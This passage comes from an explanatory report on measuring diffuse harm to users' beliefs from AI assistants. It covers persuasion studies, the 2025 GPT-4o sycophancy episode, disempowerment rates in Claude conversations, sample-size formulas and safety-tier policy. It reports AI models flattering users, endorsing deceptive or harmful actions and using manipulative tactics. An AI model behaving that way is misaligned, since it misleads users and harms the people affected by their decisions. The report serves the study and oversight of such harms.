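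These findings matter for commercial products even if no company wants to shift anyone's politics, because a developer that rewards a model for sounding convincing could unintentionally make it less accurate. But the experiments measured how people's opinions changed when models were instructed to persuade them, and a voter who changes their mind about a tax has not necessarily been misled.

Google DeepMind came closer to separating what models can do from what they do unprompted. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers measured efficacy, meaning whether the model changed minds, and propensity, meaning how often it used manipulative tactics. They measured propensity with and without telling the model to manipulate, and it used these tactics most often when told to.

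The models were least effective at manipulating people about health, where the test was whether participants came to prefer certain dietary supplements. This is mildly reassuring about campaigns to sell bad remedies, but it has little bearing on the medicine example, because an assistant can give a wrong answer by mistake without using fear or any other tactic. King also warns that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour elsewhere. Success in one subject did not predict success in another, so the supplement result can't replace a test on drug interactions.

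### Assistants that agree too readily

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, can change beliefs even when no one has instructed the model to persuade. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, including when users described deceiving or harming someone.

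The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This misplaced confidence may also harm people who never used the assistant, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology.

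If people prefer answers that flatter them, training a model on user approval can make the model worse. OpenAI discovered this after it released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and endorsing reckless decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

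In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests and a small user trial gave good results. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and it released the model. It later said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative.

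Tests for weapons or cyberattack skills could not have caught this defect, because a model needs no dangerous ability to tell people they are right. OpenAI had dropped the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework ten days before the release, but that category would probably have missed the defect too, because the update mostly confirmed what users already thought.

The episode also counts in favour of leaving such problems to ordinary product testing and monitoring, because users noticed the flattery and OpenAI reversed the change within days. But they noticed because the flattery was absurd, and a model that agreed only slightly too often would give users no striking examples to post. OpenAI also did not publish an estimate of how many people made worse decisions while the update was in use.

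### Signs of distortion in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, is the largest attempt to look for such effects outside the laboratory. The researchers used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of "disempowerment". They consider someone disempowered if an assistant leaves them with less accurate beliefs, with values that are not really their own, or acting against their own values.

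Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, typically when an assistant confirmed a user's speculative or persecutory story with words such as "confirmed" or "exactly". Severe potential for distorted value judgements appeared in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. Severe potential for distorted actions appeared in about 1 in 6,000, for example when a user let the assistant write a message to a partner and sent it unchanged.

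Rates this low would add up quickly in a popular service. Among 100 million conversations, the first would give

100,000,000 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 77,000

with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Mild cases were much more frequent, at between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each kind of distortion. That would be 1.4 million to 2 million per 100 million conversations, at least 18 times as many as the severe ones. A policy that counted only the severe cases would be choosing the smaller group, though possibly the one with more harm in total.

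Most of these cases are potential harms, not confirmed ones. The classifier rated each conversation's potential for distortion, and transcripts rarely show what the person went on to believe or do. Some users would have found agreement elsewhere, from a friend or an online forum. The figures count conversations rather than people, so one troubled person who talks to Claude every night could appear many times. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's or Gemini's.

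Users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. Ratings fell below the usual level where the transcript suggested that the user had acted on distorted values or sent messages they regretted. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. Users can come to regret an action, but they don't notice that anything went wrong while they still hold the false belief. Complaints and ratings are therefore a particularly weak signal of harm to belief.

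Sharma and colleagues also found that, in conversations on which users had left feedback, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not determine why, and the trend does not prove that the models got worse, because users may have changed what they talk about or come to trust assistants with more personal matters.

### Fewer views and settled questions

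Evidence that assistants narrow the range of views is thinner, and some of it concerns what people write. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Readers judged the stories written with ideas from a model to be more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more. This does not show that people who write similar stories also come to hold similar beliefs.

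When language models learn from text that other models wrote, mistakes and omissions can build up over successive generations. Hodel and West (2025) studied this effect in the models themselves in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, trained each model on its share, and then repeatedly retrained the models on their combined output. After each round, Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

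A single model did best over the first few rounds because it had all the data, but over ten rounds a group of four did best on average. The single-model system declined more steeply when the model was larger. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with genuine text slowed the decline, but having several models was still an advantage. So if most people relied on one model, and its successors learned from a web filled with its output, everyone's information could deteriorate together. The experiment suggests how this could happen but doesn't measure how much it is happening now. Its models had about 125 million to 350 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's assistants, and no people took part.

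Narrowing can also occur within a single answer. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe cases where a question has several legitimate readings and a model picks one without saying so. In 2023, for instance, an Iowa school district asked ChatGPT which library books depicted "sex acts", a phrase in a new state law, instead of having people read the books and argue about what the phrase covered. In another of their examples, a tutoring chatbot told a student what the green light in *The Great Gatsby* represents, as though the question were settled.

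Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people settle ambiguous questions all the time, and that an assistant that refused to would be useless. But they say assistants may differ from people because the same interpretation can reach a huge number of users, users may treat a polished reply as final, and nobody can appeal against an assistant's interpretation as they could against a court's. Their work classifies risks but doesn't estimate how common they are. Many answers that settle ambiguous questions contain no factual error, so none of the accuracy tests described above would detect the problem.

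### Between an answer and an injury

These results can't be multiplied together because several of the numbers needed are missing, and even exposure is uncertain. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults were using chatbots to get information about the election. The figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Schaul and Duncan cite another recent survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The wording of the questions may explain much of the fivefold difference.

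The 5.9% rate of misleading voting answers does not apply to all the chatbot users in Pew's survey. Most of them had asked about candidates or issues, while the 5.9% concerns deadlines, dates and other practical rules. The number of questions will also have varied, with some people asking once and others twenty times.

The largest gap in the evidence is what voters believe after reading an answer, which none of the election tests measured. Someone who sees the wrong date for an election may also see the right one on a poster, and many answers include a link to an official source. Nobody knows what share of people who receive a misleading answer find the truth in time. If 90% do, the harm is a tenth of what the error rate suggests, and if 20% do, it is four fifths.

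Researchers know even less about what people do with the beliefs they keep. Experiments record ratings, intentions and choices in simulated settings. Nobody has counted the voters who missed a deadline, or the patients who combined two medicines, because an assistant misinformed them. News reports and lawsuits describe individual cases, but researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from these without knowing how many people received similar answers and came to no harm.

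Researchers also know little about how long these changes in belief last or how far they spread. The follow-ups at one and two months come from conversations designed to persuade. A passing error about a medicine might fade sooner, or it might become a habit if the person takes the medicine every day. Researchers have measured what people say they would share after a conversation about a conspiracy theory, but not how far an assistant's ordinary mistakes spread to people who never used it.

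Nobody has counted the benefits either, though a chatbot that debunks a rumour or explains a ballot measure may improve millions of decisions. The experiments show that assistants can leave people better or worse informed, depending on the assistant's instructions, its sources and the question, but not which effect is larger across the billions of conversations outside experiments.

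## How could the total be measured for a deployed AI system?

Researchers could estimate the total harm to belief from an AI assistant by measuring its parts separately. For a single mistaken belief, such as that two medicines are safe together, the expected total is

people exposed × change in the share who hold the belief × chance that a believer acts on it × harm when they do.

The second term compares users with a counterfactual baseline, so it can be negative. A full estimate would require repeating the calculation for every important belief and adding up the results.

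The medicine example combined the last two terms by assuming that 1 in 1,000 people with the false belief acts on it and suffers serious harm. For instance, 1 in 20 might take both drugs, and 1 in 50 of those people might have a serious reaction.

### The medicine example with ranges

Nobody would know these numbers exactly. The table gives each one an invented range.

| | Low | Original | High |
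|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask about a medicine | 80 million | 100 million | 120 million |
| Share who gain a mistaken belief | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Serious harms per 1,000 mistaken believers | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious harms per year | 160 | 2,000 | 7,200 |

The highest estimate of the total is 45 times the lowest, because the estimates vary by a factor of 1.5 for the number of people exposed, 3 for the share misled, and 10 for the rate of harm. Knowing the exact number of people exposed would only narrow the range to between 200 and 6,000 harms, whereas knowing that the rate of harm was exactly 1 per 1,000 would narrow it to between 800 and 3,600. A researcher who could run only one study should therefore measure how often the belief harms people who hold it.

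The extremes are also unlikely, because all three numbers would have to be low or all three high. If we treat each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale and assume the errors are independent, the combined interval runs from about 300 to 3,900 harms. That is still wide, but a rough estimate can be enough for some decisions. For example, even 160 harms is more than three times a floor of 50.

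### Subtracting the baseline

The 2% in the original example covers only people who would not otherwise have held the mistaken belief. A survey of users would instead find everyone who holds it, including people who would have got it from another source. Suppose that 2% of users are mistaken after asking the assistant, but that the source they would otherwise have used misleads 3%:

100,000,000 × (0.02 − 0.03) × 0.001 = −1,000

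The assistant now prevents 1,000 serious harms a year. If the other source misled only 1%, the same assistant would cause 1,000.

The average can also hide a group that is worse off. Suppose 80 million of the users would otherwise have searched the web, which misleads 3.5% of them, and 20 million would have phoned a pharmacist, who misleads 1%. The average is still 3%, but the two groups fare differently:

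80,000,000 × (0.02 − 0.035) × 0.001 = −1,200

20,000,000 × (0.02 − 0.01) × 0.001 = +200

The assistant still prevents 1,000 harms overall, but 200 more people come to harm among those who stopped phoning the pharmacist.

A few experiments suggest what people would do instead. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. When asked how their social lives had changed, some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI system. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people learned about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google Search, and took a knowledge test before and after. The researchers used a version of Google without AI summaries to keep the two conditions clearly different. This is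 sensible for studying the effect of generative AI, but many people who gave up ChatGPT today would still see an AI summary when they searched.

### What to count

The simplest unit is the share of people who hold a false belief. It fits directly into the formula but misses changes in confidence. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) therefore proposes recording how much each belief changed, and whether it flipped, strengthened or weakened.

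Researchers can check whether confidence fits the evidence with the *Brier score*. Each person states how likely a claim is to be true, from 0 to 1. The score is the average squared gap between that number and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Suppose people are 70% sure of a set of claims, and 70% of the claims are true. Their score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

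If an assistant makes them 95% sure of the same claims, the score worsens to

0.7 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.27.

They accept exactly as many false claims as before, so a count of false beliefs would show no change.

Accuracy and confidence can also change independently in practice. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment in three countries in which a chatbot improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.097 standard deviations but had no significant overall effect on their confidence. Chatbot users in one subgroup became less certain, which the researchers thought might be appropriate after those users had seen evidence against their view. The researchers warned against reading much into this finding because it was one significant result among many that were not.

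*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) tested people in three sessions over four weeks, using a design that could detect dependence on an assistant. Participants judged news items alone, judged them again after discussing them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot helped with the items they discussed but did not make them better at judging news by themselves. Only 67 people completed the study, so its design is more useful than its estimates.

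Health and financial outcomes matter more directly than beliefs, and they can be compared across topics because people already know how to measure the harm from an injury caused by a drug interaction or a fine for missing a tax deadline. But these outcomes are rare or slow to appear, and they leave out the value of understanding something correctly. Measuring both therefore works best, using beliefs to detect that something has gone wrong and outcomes to judge how much it matters.

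### Questions without a settled answer

All of these measures except outcomes need an answer key. Pharmacists can supply one for drug interactions and election officials can for voting deadlines, but nobody can for whether a country should admit more immigrants. A researcher who scored answers to that question anyway would be measuring how well they matched the researcher's own opinion.

For contested questions, a study can measure how people think instead of what they conclude. *Search or Chat?* (2026) tests whether people who research a debated topic with a chatbot encounter a narrower range of arguments, and reason less critically, than people who use a search engine.

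Narrowing can also occur across a population. One simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree. If opinion is split evenly between two positions, that chance is 50%. If it moves to 80% and 20%, the chance falls to

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

This measure does not show which position is right. It also can't show whether the change is bad, because people may converge after hearing better evidence. An estimate should therefore list contested questions separately from the count of false beliefs.

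### Counting the people exposed

A company knows how many accounts used its assistant, and can classify conversations to count those about medicines. Outsiders mostly rely on surveys, whose results differ. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults in which 17% used AI for health, a category that included symptom checkers and fitness apps. The surveys differ in date and wording, so both figures could be right.

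Browsing data record what appeared on people's screens, which they may not remember. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that about 18% of a panel's Google searches produced an AI Overview, Google's summary above the search results, based on results pages collected in April 2025. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) recorded overviews for about 42% of searches in early 2026. Some of the increase may reflect the later study's sample of active desktop users, but an exposure estimate could still go out of date within a year.

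Counting users also leaves out people who encounter AI indirectly. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from air pollution research between personal exposure, here from using an AI tool oneself, and ambient exposure, through institutions and other people. They compare relying on companies' data to studying smoking with data only from cigarette buyers.

### Reading samples of conversations

A company can measure how often its answers are wrong by having experts check a random sample of real conversations. To protect privacy, it can use an AI model to read them and show researchers only counts and summaries. Sharma and colleagues used this method to study conversations with Claude. One model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as technical tasks, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

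They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or 48,000 per 100 million. They think this figure is probably too low, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it. Privacy restrictions also limited them to single conversations, so they could not see a belief develop over several weeks.

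The classifier adds its own errors. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level can separate moderate from severe. False alarms especially distort estimates of rare harms. Suppose 76 of every 100,000 conversations are truly severe, the rate Sharma and colleagues reported. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would add about 100 false cases and more than double the count.

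The overall rate also depends on what people talk about. About 5% of conversations about healthcare and wellness had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. An estimate for medicines should therefore use the rate found in conversations about medicines.

The company could ask a random sample of users a factual question a few days later to find out what they believe. Asking only users would provide no baseline, but comparing them with non-users would introduce *self-selection*, because people choose whether to use an assistant. Users may be younger, better educated or more worried about their health. Li and colleagues give the example of a four-week chatbot trial that found no significant effects of the assigned conditions, although people who chose to use the chatbot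 more, perhaps because they were already struggling, had worse outcomes.

### Withholding an assistant or a feature

Researchers can solve the self-selection problem by withholding an assistant or one of its features from a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with everyone else. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people who installed a browser extension. For two weeks, the extension hid AI Overviews from a random group and moved the other results up to fill the space, which participants generally did not notice.

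On searches that would normally show an overview, people clicked on 0.61 ordinary results per search when it was removed and 0.38 when it was shown. Removing the overviews did not affect how satisfied people were with their searches. Agarwal and Sen did not test what anyone had learned, but adding a short quiz would make their method a test of belief. The experiment worked less well for a third group, whom the extension redirected to Google's conversational search. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around the redirection.

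Withholding a whole assistant is harder. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to find 625 participants, and blocked 36 AI services. They assigned one group to give up AI for two weeks and a comparison group to give it up for only one day. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the comparison group, which could bias the results if the people who left differed from those who stayed. Of the two-week participants who finished, 19% had broken the rules. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, but the study was designed to detect effects of at least 0.3, so the result needs replication in a larger study.

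Taking away an assistant may not undo its past influence, as with X's feed algorithm, so a trial should test people on questions they first look into after the trial begins.

The owner of a product can run a much larger trial. Before launching an AI answer feature, the *Washington Post* assigned it to some readers but not others. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 of these readers, of whom 10,922 saw AI answers above the usual search results. The trial was imperfect because the share of readers who got the feature varied from day to day, and the groups differed slightly before their first search. The researchers adjusted for those differences and got similar results.

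### Using a staggered release

Companies often release a feature in one country before another, which allows the kind of comparison that economists used to study Fox News. AI Overviews, for example, became standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used this delay to compare about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German or French versions. Visits from search engines to the English versions fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones.

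Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and many American searches produced no overview. The result therefore includes many readers whom the change did not affect. If the whole 5.45% drop came from American readers, their visits fell by about 14%. A study of belief would have the same problem, and a small effect could disappear in the average. Agarwal and Sen add that something else might have changed traffic in one language at the same time.

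Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could do their study afterwards because Wikipedia publishes its traffic. Nobody keeps a comparable monthly record of what people believe about medicines, so researchers would have to start a survey in both countries before the release, and the company would have to tell them about it in advance.

### From a mistaken belief to an injury

The rate of harm, which has the widest range in the medicine example, is also the hardest to observe directly, because researchers have to correct any dangerous belief they find.

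The rate is easier to estimate in two parts. Medical records can show how often people who take both drugs are injured, which doesn't depend on AI. Only the chance that someone with the mistaken belief takes both drugs requires new research. Surveyors could ask people what they did, then correct the mistaken belief.

Case reports can show researchers which harms to look for, but not how common those harms are. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from people who chose to report harm to their own or someone else's mental health. Many described delusions that a chatbot had seemed to confirm. The paper recommends prospective monitoring of users.

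### How many people a study needs

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a paper on AI decision-making, includes the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Suppose researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The formula then simplifies to

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) ÷ d²,

where n is the number of people in each group, p is the average share who hold the belief, and d is the difference between the groups. If about half of people hold the belief, a one-point difference requires

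16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01² = 40,000 people per group,

and a difference of 0.2 points requires

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.002² = 1,000,000 people per group.

Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, a difference of 0.2 percentage points would be 2.4 million people. The table shows the smallest difference each of three experiments could have detected if it had asked a single factual question that half of people get wrong.

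| Experiment | People compared | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 500 who finished | 13 points |
| Agarwal and Sen | About 770 in the two main groups | 10 points |
| *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* | 37,561 | 1.6 points |

The medicine example is easier to test, because few people hold the mistaken belief. Detecting a difference between 2% and 3% takes about 3,900 people per group. A well-funded university team could manage that, though all the participants would have to be people who had asked about the medicine. Detecting the resulting difference in injuries, between 20 and 30 per million people, would take 4 million people per group. Measuring the belief and estimating the injuries from it is therefore far more practical than waiting for injuries.

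Researchers can reduce the number of people they need by testing each person before and after using the assistant. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, the study needs only about half as many people. Asking twenty questions instead of one also helps if the assistant affects most of the answers, but it hides the effect if the assistant is wrong about only one.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends accepting only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm for new causal claims, which would raise the required sample size from 40,000 people per group to about 67,000. A trial that had to detect the same difference within a subgroup making up 5% of users would need 20 times as many people overall.

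### Users who influence one another, and models that change

Mistakes that spread from users to non-users make the effect look smaller in a trial, just as they do in an attributable fraction. One solution is to assign whole towns or workplaces instead of individuals. But people in the same town resemble one another, so each additional person provides less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

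1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of people studied in each town and r is how closely their answers correlate. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, so 40,000 people per group would become 440,000.

Companies may also replace a model before a study of it ends. *Principles and Guidelines* advises keeping the same version throughout. A company could do this for participants, but a year later the results would describe a product nobody else was using. Parikh and colleagues point out that assistants also adapt to each user, so two people with the same model may not receive the same treatment. But they note that a sudden change in a model or its safety filters can serve as a natural experiment.

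Another approach is to measure the model's errors separately from people's responses to them. Evaluators can check within days of each release what share of the model's answers about a medicine are wrong. The share of people who believe a wrong answer takes longer to measure but may change more slowly. Multiplying the new error rate by the earlier belief rate gives an updated estimate without a new trial, provided that the new model's mistakes are about as convincing as the old one's.

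Some changes appear only after repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, people felt closer to the model and disclosed more to it over successive sessions. Several of these changes were similar in every experimental group, so personalisation could not explain them. Researchers who followed only users of the personalised model might have attributed the changes to personalisation.

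### Who could carry out the measurement

Two groups of a million would be one in 600 of ChatGPT's weekly users, so OpenAI has enough users to detect a difference of 0.2 points. It would also have to persuade them to answer a question, and if only 2% of those asked did, it would have to ask 100 million.

Technology companies already run randomised experiments, but usually to measure something other than harm to users' beliefs. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) tests a search platform's measure of user success against the number of sessions per user in twelve experiments. The measure includes "good abandonment", when someone leaves without clicking because the results page answered their question. Someone who believed a wrong answer there would also leave without clicking, so the platform could record a mistake as a success.

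Outside researchers have fewer options because companies hold most of the data on long-term use (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term Measurements*). They can use browser extensions, public collections of transcripts, or conversations donated by users, though the donors may not be typical. Researchers can also simulate users with AI models. This exposes nobody to harm, but the simulations tend to become unrealistic over long periods and can't show what a real user would believe.

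Mitchell and colleagues want developers to consider long-term effects on users when they train and evaluate models. Parikh and colleagues call for studies that follow large groups of people over time, registries of AI exposure, and laws that require companies to share data. They say no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes. Li and colleagues want evidence about sustained use to inform decisions to release assistants that give recurring personal advice. They want independent researchers to be able to examine that evidence under suitable controls, but warn against using the search for harmful patterns to justify unlimited surveillance.

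Government work is at an earlier stage. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) published a report on the challenges of monitoring AI systems after release, based on three workshops and a review of research. The report records repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, effects on society as a whole are particularly difficult to monitor, partly because meaningful measures of them are hard to define.

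A first study of settled factual questions would not have to wait for that guidance. A company could choose 50 questions about common medicines, have pharmacists write the correct answers, and randomly give users who ask those questions either the assistant's current answer or a version that pharmacists have checked. A one-question survey a week later would show how many mistaken beliefs the checked answers prevented. The study would measure the harm from the current answers, not the assistant's net effect.

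## Should the tiers be widened, or should something else do the job?

A company that measured how many people its assistant misleads would still have to decide how to respond. It could hold back the release, as it would if the model had a dangerous ability. Defenders of narrow tiers can accept that diffuse harm is large and still think that holding back the release is the wrong response.

### Few triggers for a power to halt

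The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes a detailed case for narrow tiers. It thinks they suit risks with four features: the model makes the harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines do; the harm could be severe and large in scale; there is a credible, even if unlikely, path to it; and it could happen instantly or be irreversible, leaving developers little time to react.

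The medicine example, with its 2,000 serious injuries a year, clearly fails only on speed. The path to harm is credible, and the injuries are in addition to any that people's other sources would have caused. Whether the harm is severe enough is arguable. The Forum refers to severe harm to many people or economic damage of tens of billions of dollars, and notes that Britain's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people.

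The Forum also values the "if-then" form of the tiers, in which a company decides beforehand what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. That decision has to hold even when a rival has just launched a better product, which is more likely if there are three or four thresholds that everyone at the company takes seriously. With 40 thresholds, most new models would reach at least one, and managers would get used to granting exceptions.

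This is a good reason to limit which harms can stop a release, but a weaker reason to limit which harms a company counts, because a trigger can lead to a milder response than a halt. Suppose a company promised to correct its assistant within 30 days if pharmacists found that more than 1% of its answers about common drug interactions were wrong. That trigger is clearer than Google's "severe scale", and it would not delay a launch. The Forum acknowledges that estimates of extreme risks are mostly qualitative, so triggers for catastrophes are not especially clear.

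### Correcting harm after release

The mistake in the medicine example injures about 167 people a month. If the company takes two months to find and correct it, about 333 people are injured. To prevent those injuries too, the company would have to delay every model until somebody had tested it on every subject people ask about. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days, which suggests that companies can act fast when they know about a problem.

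This harm is hard to detect because a patient who has a bad reaction to two drugs may never suspect the assistant. If nobody noticed for three years, 6,000 people would be injured, and no month would look worse than the one before.

Correcting the model also does not correct the people it has already misled, who may go on taking both drugs. The company knows who asked and could write to them, as car makers do when brakes are faulty. It could do less for a user whose views have narrowed over hundreds of conversations, because there is no single statement to retract. The case for correcting harm later is therefore good for factual mistakes that a company actively looks for, but poor for narrowed views and dependence.

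### What testers can find out before release

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) consider how far AI safety should extend beyond physical harm. They write about system safety, the branch of engineering that tries to stop complex systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants from hurting people. They would include psychological harm, defined as emotional or mental suffering or distress, but leave out systemic harms such as the spread of misinformation or the erosion of democratic norms.

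Their main reason is that engineers' existing methods cannot identify or evaluate the risk of systemic harms, because these harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy. They cite other researchers who consider such harms in some sense "non-testable", because nobody can detect them in a model's outputs. They also fear that safety engineers would become responsible for almost everything. One journalist they quote asks readers to imagine America's workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination.

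Their proposal would cover more diffuse harm than it first appears to. The 2,000 injuries are physical harms, the oldest and least controversial concern of safety engineering. Distress in a user who has grown suspicious of everyone would count as psychological harm. Fearnley and colleagues also mention "cognitive atrophy", which might include some forms of dependence. The proposal would not cover the 1,998,000 people who are mistaken but neither injured nor distressed, or any loss of variety in public debate.

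Some of these harms are also easier to test for than others. Pharmacists can check an assistant's answers before release. During a staged release, a company could run a trial with several thousand users to measure how many believe the wrong answers. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an assistant will weaken a country's public debate over ten years.

Engineers could analyse the medicine example without a theory of how AI affects society, using a *bow-tie diagram*, a method that Fearnley and colleagues demonstrate. They would put the unwanted event, a wrong answer about a drug interaction, in the middle. On the left they would list its causes, such as an outdated source, and controls that prevent it, such as checking answers against an official drug database. On the right they would list its consequences and controls that limit them, such as a reminder to ask a pharmacist.

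### Who would decide what is true?

If a release depended on what users came to believe, someone would have to decide which beliefs were false. A government with that power could use it against its critics, and a company might train its assistant to avoid offending the government. The Frontier Model Forum points out that countries generally agree about extreme risks, but culture may shape how they see other AI risks. For example, governments that agree about nerve gas may disagree about religion or who started a war.

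The American digital rights group EFF raised a similar concern about the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large online services to assess risks to society. EFF warned that the Act's vague categories could lead companies to remove much lawful speech. European regulators reply that the Act involves no rulings on individual posts, according to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. This is only partly reassuring, because a company that fears a large fine may remove anything doubtful without being ordered to.

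The objection is strong for contested political questions but much weaker for drug interactions, since regulators already approve the leaflets that come with medicines. A rule could cover only questions that recognised professional bodies have published answers to. Even then, a government that distrusted vaccines could rewrite the official advice, and accurate answers would count as errors. It would be safer to take the answers from several independent bodies, and to penalise companies for failing to measure and correct mistakes rather than for any particular statement.

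### If the assistant does more good than harm

In the version of the medicine example where people's other sources mislead 3% of them, the assistant prevents 1,000 serious injuries a year. A safety rule would therefore lead to 500 more injuries if it kept the assistant off the market for six months, or if it was so strict that the company stopped answering questions about medicines for that long. This is a realistic concern because assistants left people better informed in some experiments.

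But the company can also improve the answers. If it reduced the share of users misled from 2% to 1%, it would prevent a further

100,000,000 × (0.02 − 0.01) × 0.001 = 1,000

injuries a year. The assistant's benefits are no reason to leave its mistakes uncorrected. They are, however, the best reason not to halt releases over diffuse harm, because a halt withholds the correct answers along with the wrong ones.

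### The documents that are supposed to cover the gap

Companies say that other policies cover the harms their tiers leave out. This division makes sense if, under those policies, someone measures the harm, some result would force a change, and outsiders can check.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, says that the company's models should express uncertainty honestly, avoid flattering users and not steer people towards an agenda. These rules address unintended distortion much more directly than the Preparedness Framework does. In 2025 OpenAI said that it had begun testing models against the rules with sets of difficult prompts. These tests measure the models' responses, not their effect on users' beliefs.

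A written rule also needs a test that can delay a release. The *Model Spec* had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI later promised, outside the tiers, to block launches over such behaviour, but it did not specify the level at which it must act. Outsiders can compare an assistant's answers with the published rules, but they cannot see how often it breaks them in private conversations.

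Anthropic's usage policy mainly governs what customers do with Claude, its AI model. For example, it forbids influence operations and requires a qualified professional to review certain medical advice that businesses give consumers with Claude's help. Anthropic looks for violations and can close accounts. But no customer has broken a rule when Claude gives a wrong answer to someone who asks about a headache.

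The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, and uses in training, describes the problem of scale more directly. Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and to protect people's ability to reason for themselves. It explains that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. But the constitution sets no error rate or number of misled users at which Anthropic must change or withdraw a model.

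Anthropic's research on societal impacts includes measurements, such as Sharma and colleagues' estimates of how often Claude might distort users' beliefs. But no rate, however high, would have obliged Anthropic to change Claude. Outsiders can examine the method but cannot repeat the study on the same conversations, which are private.

The *Model Spec* and the constitution set standards, and researchers measure some of the effects, but nobody has to act when the effects fall short of the standards. Lawsuits cannot fill this gap, because a person has to suspect that the assistant harmed them before they sue.

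### A lower tier for manipulation

A company could widen the tiers by adding a lower level for manipulation, as Google has done for weapons and for models that undermine human control. A model might reach this level if it could modestly change people's beliefs in a persuasion trial. The company would then monitor the model more closely or limit some of its uses.

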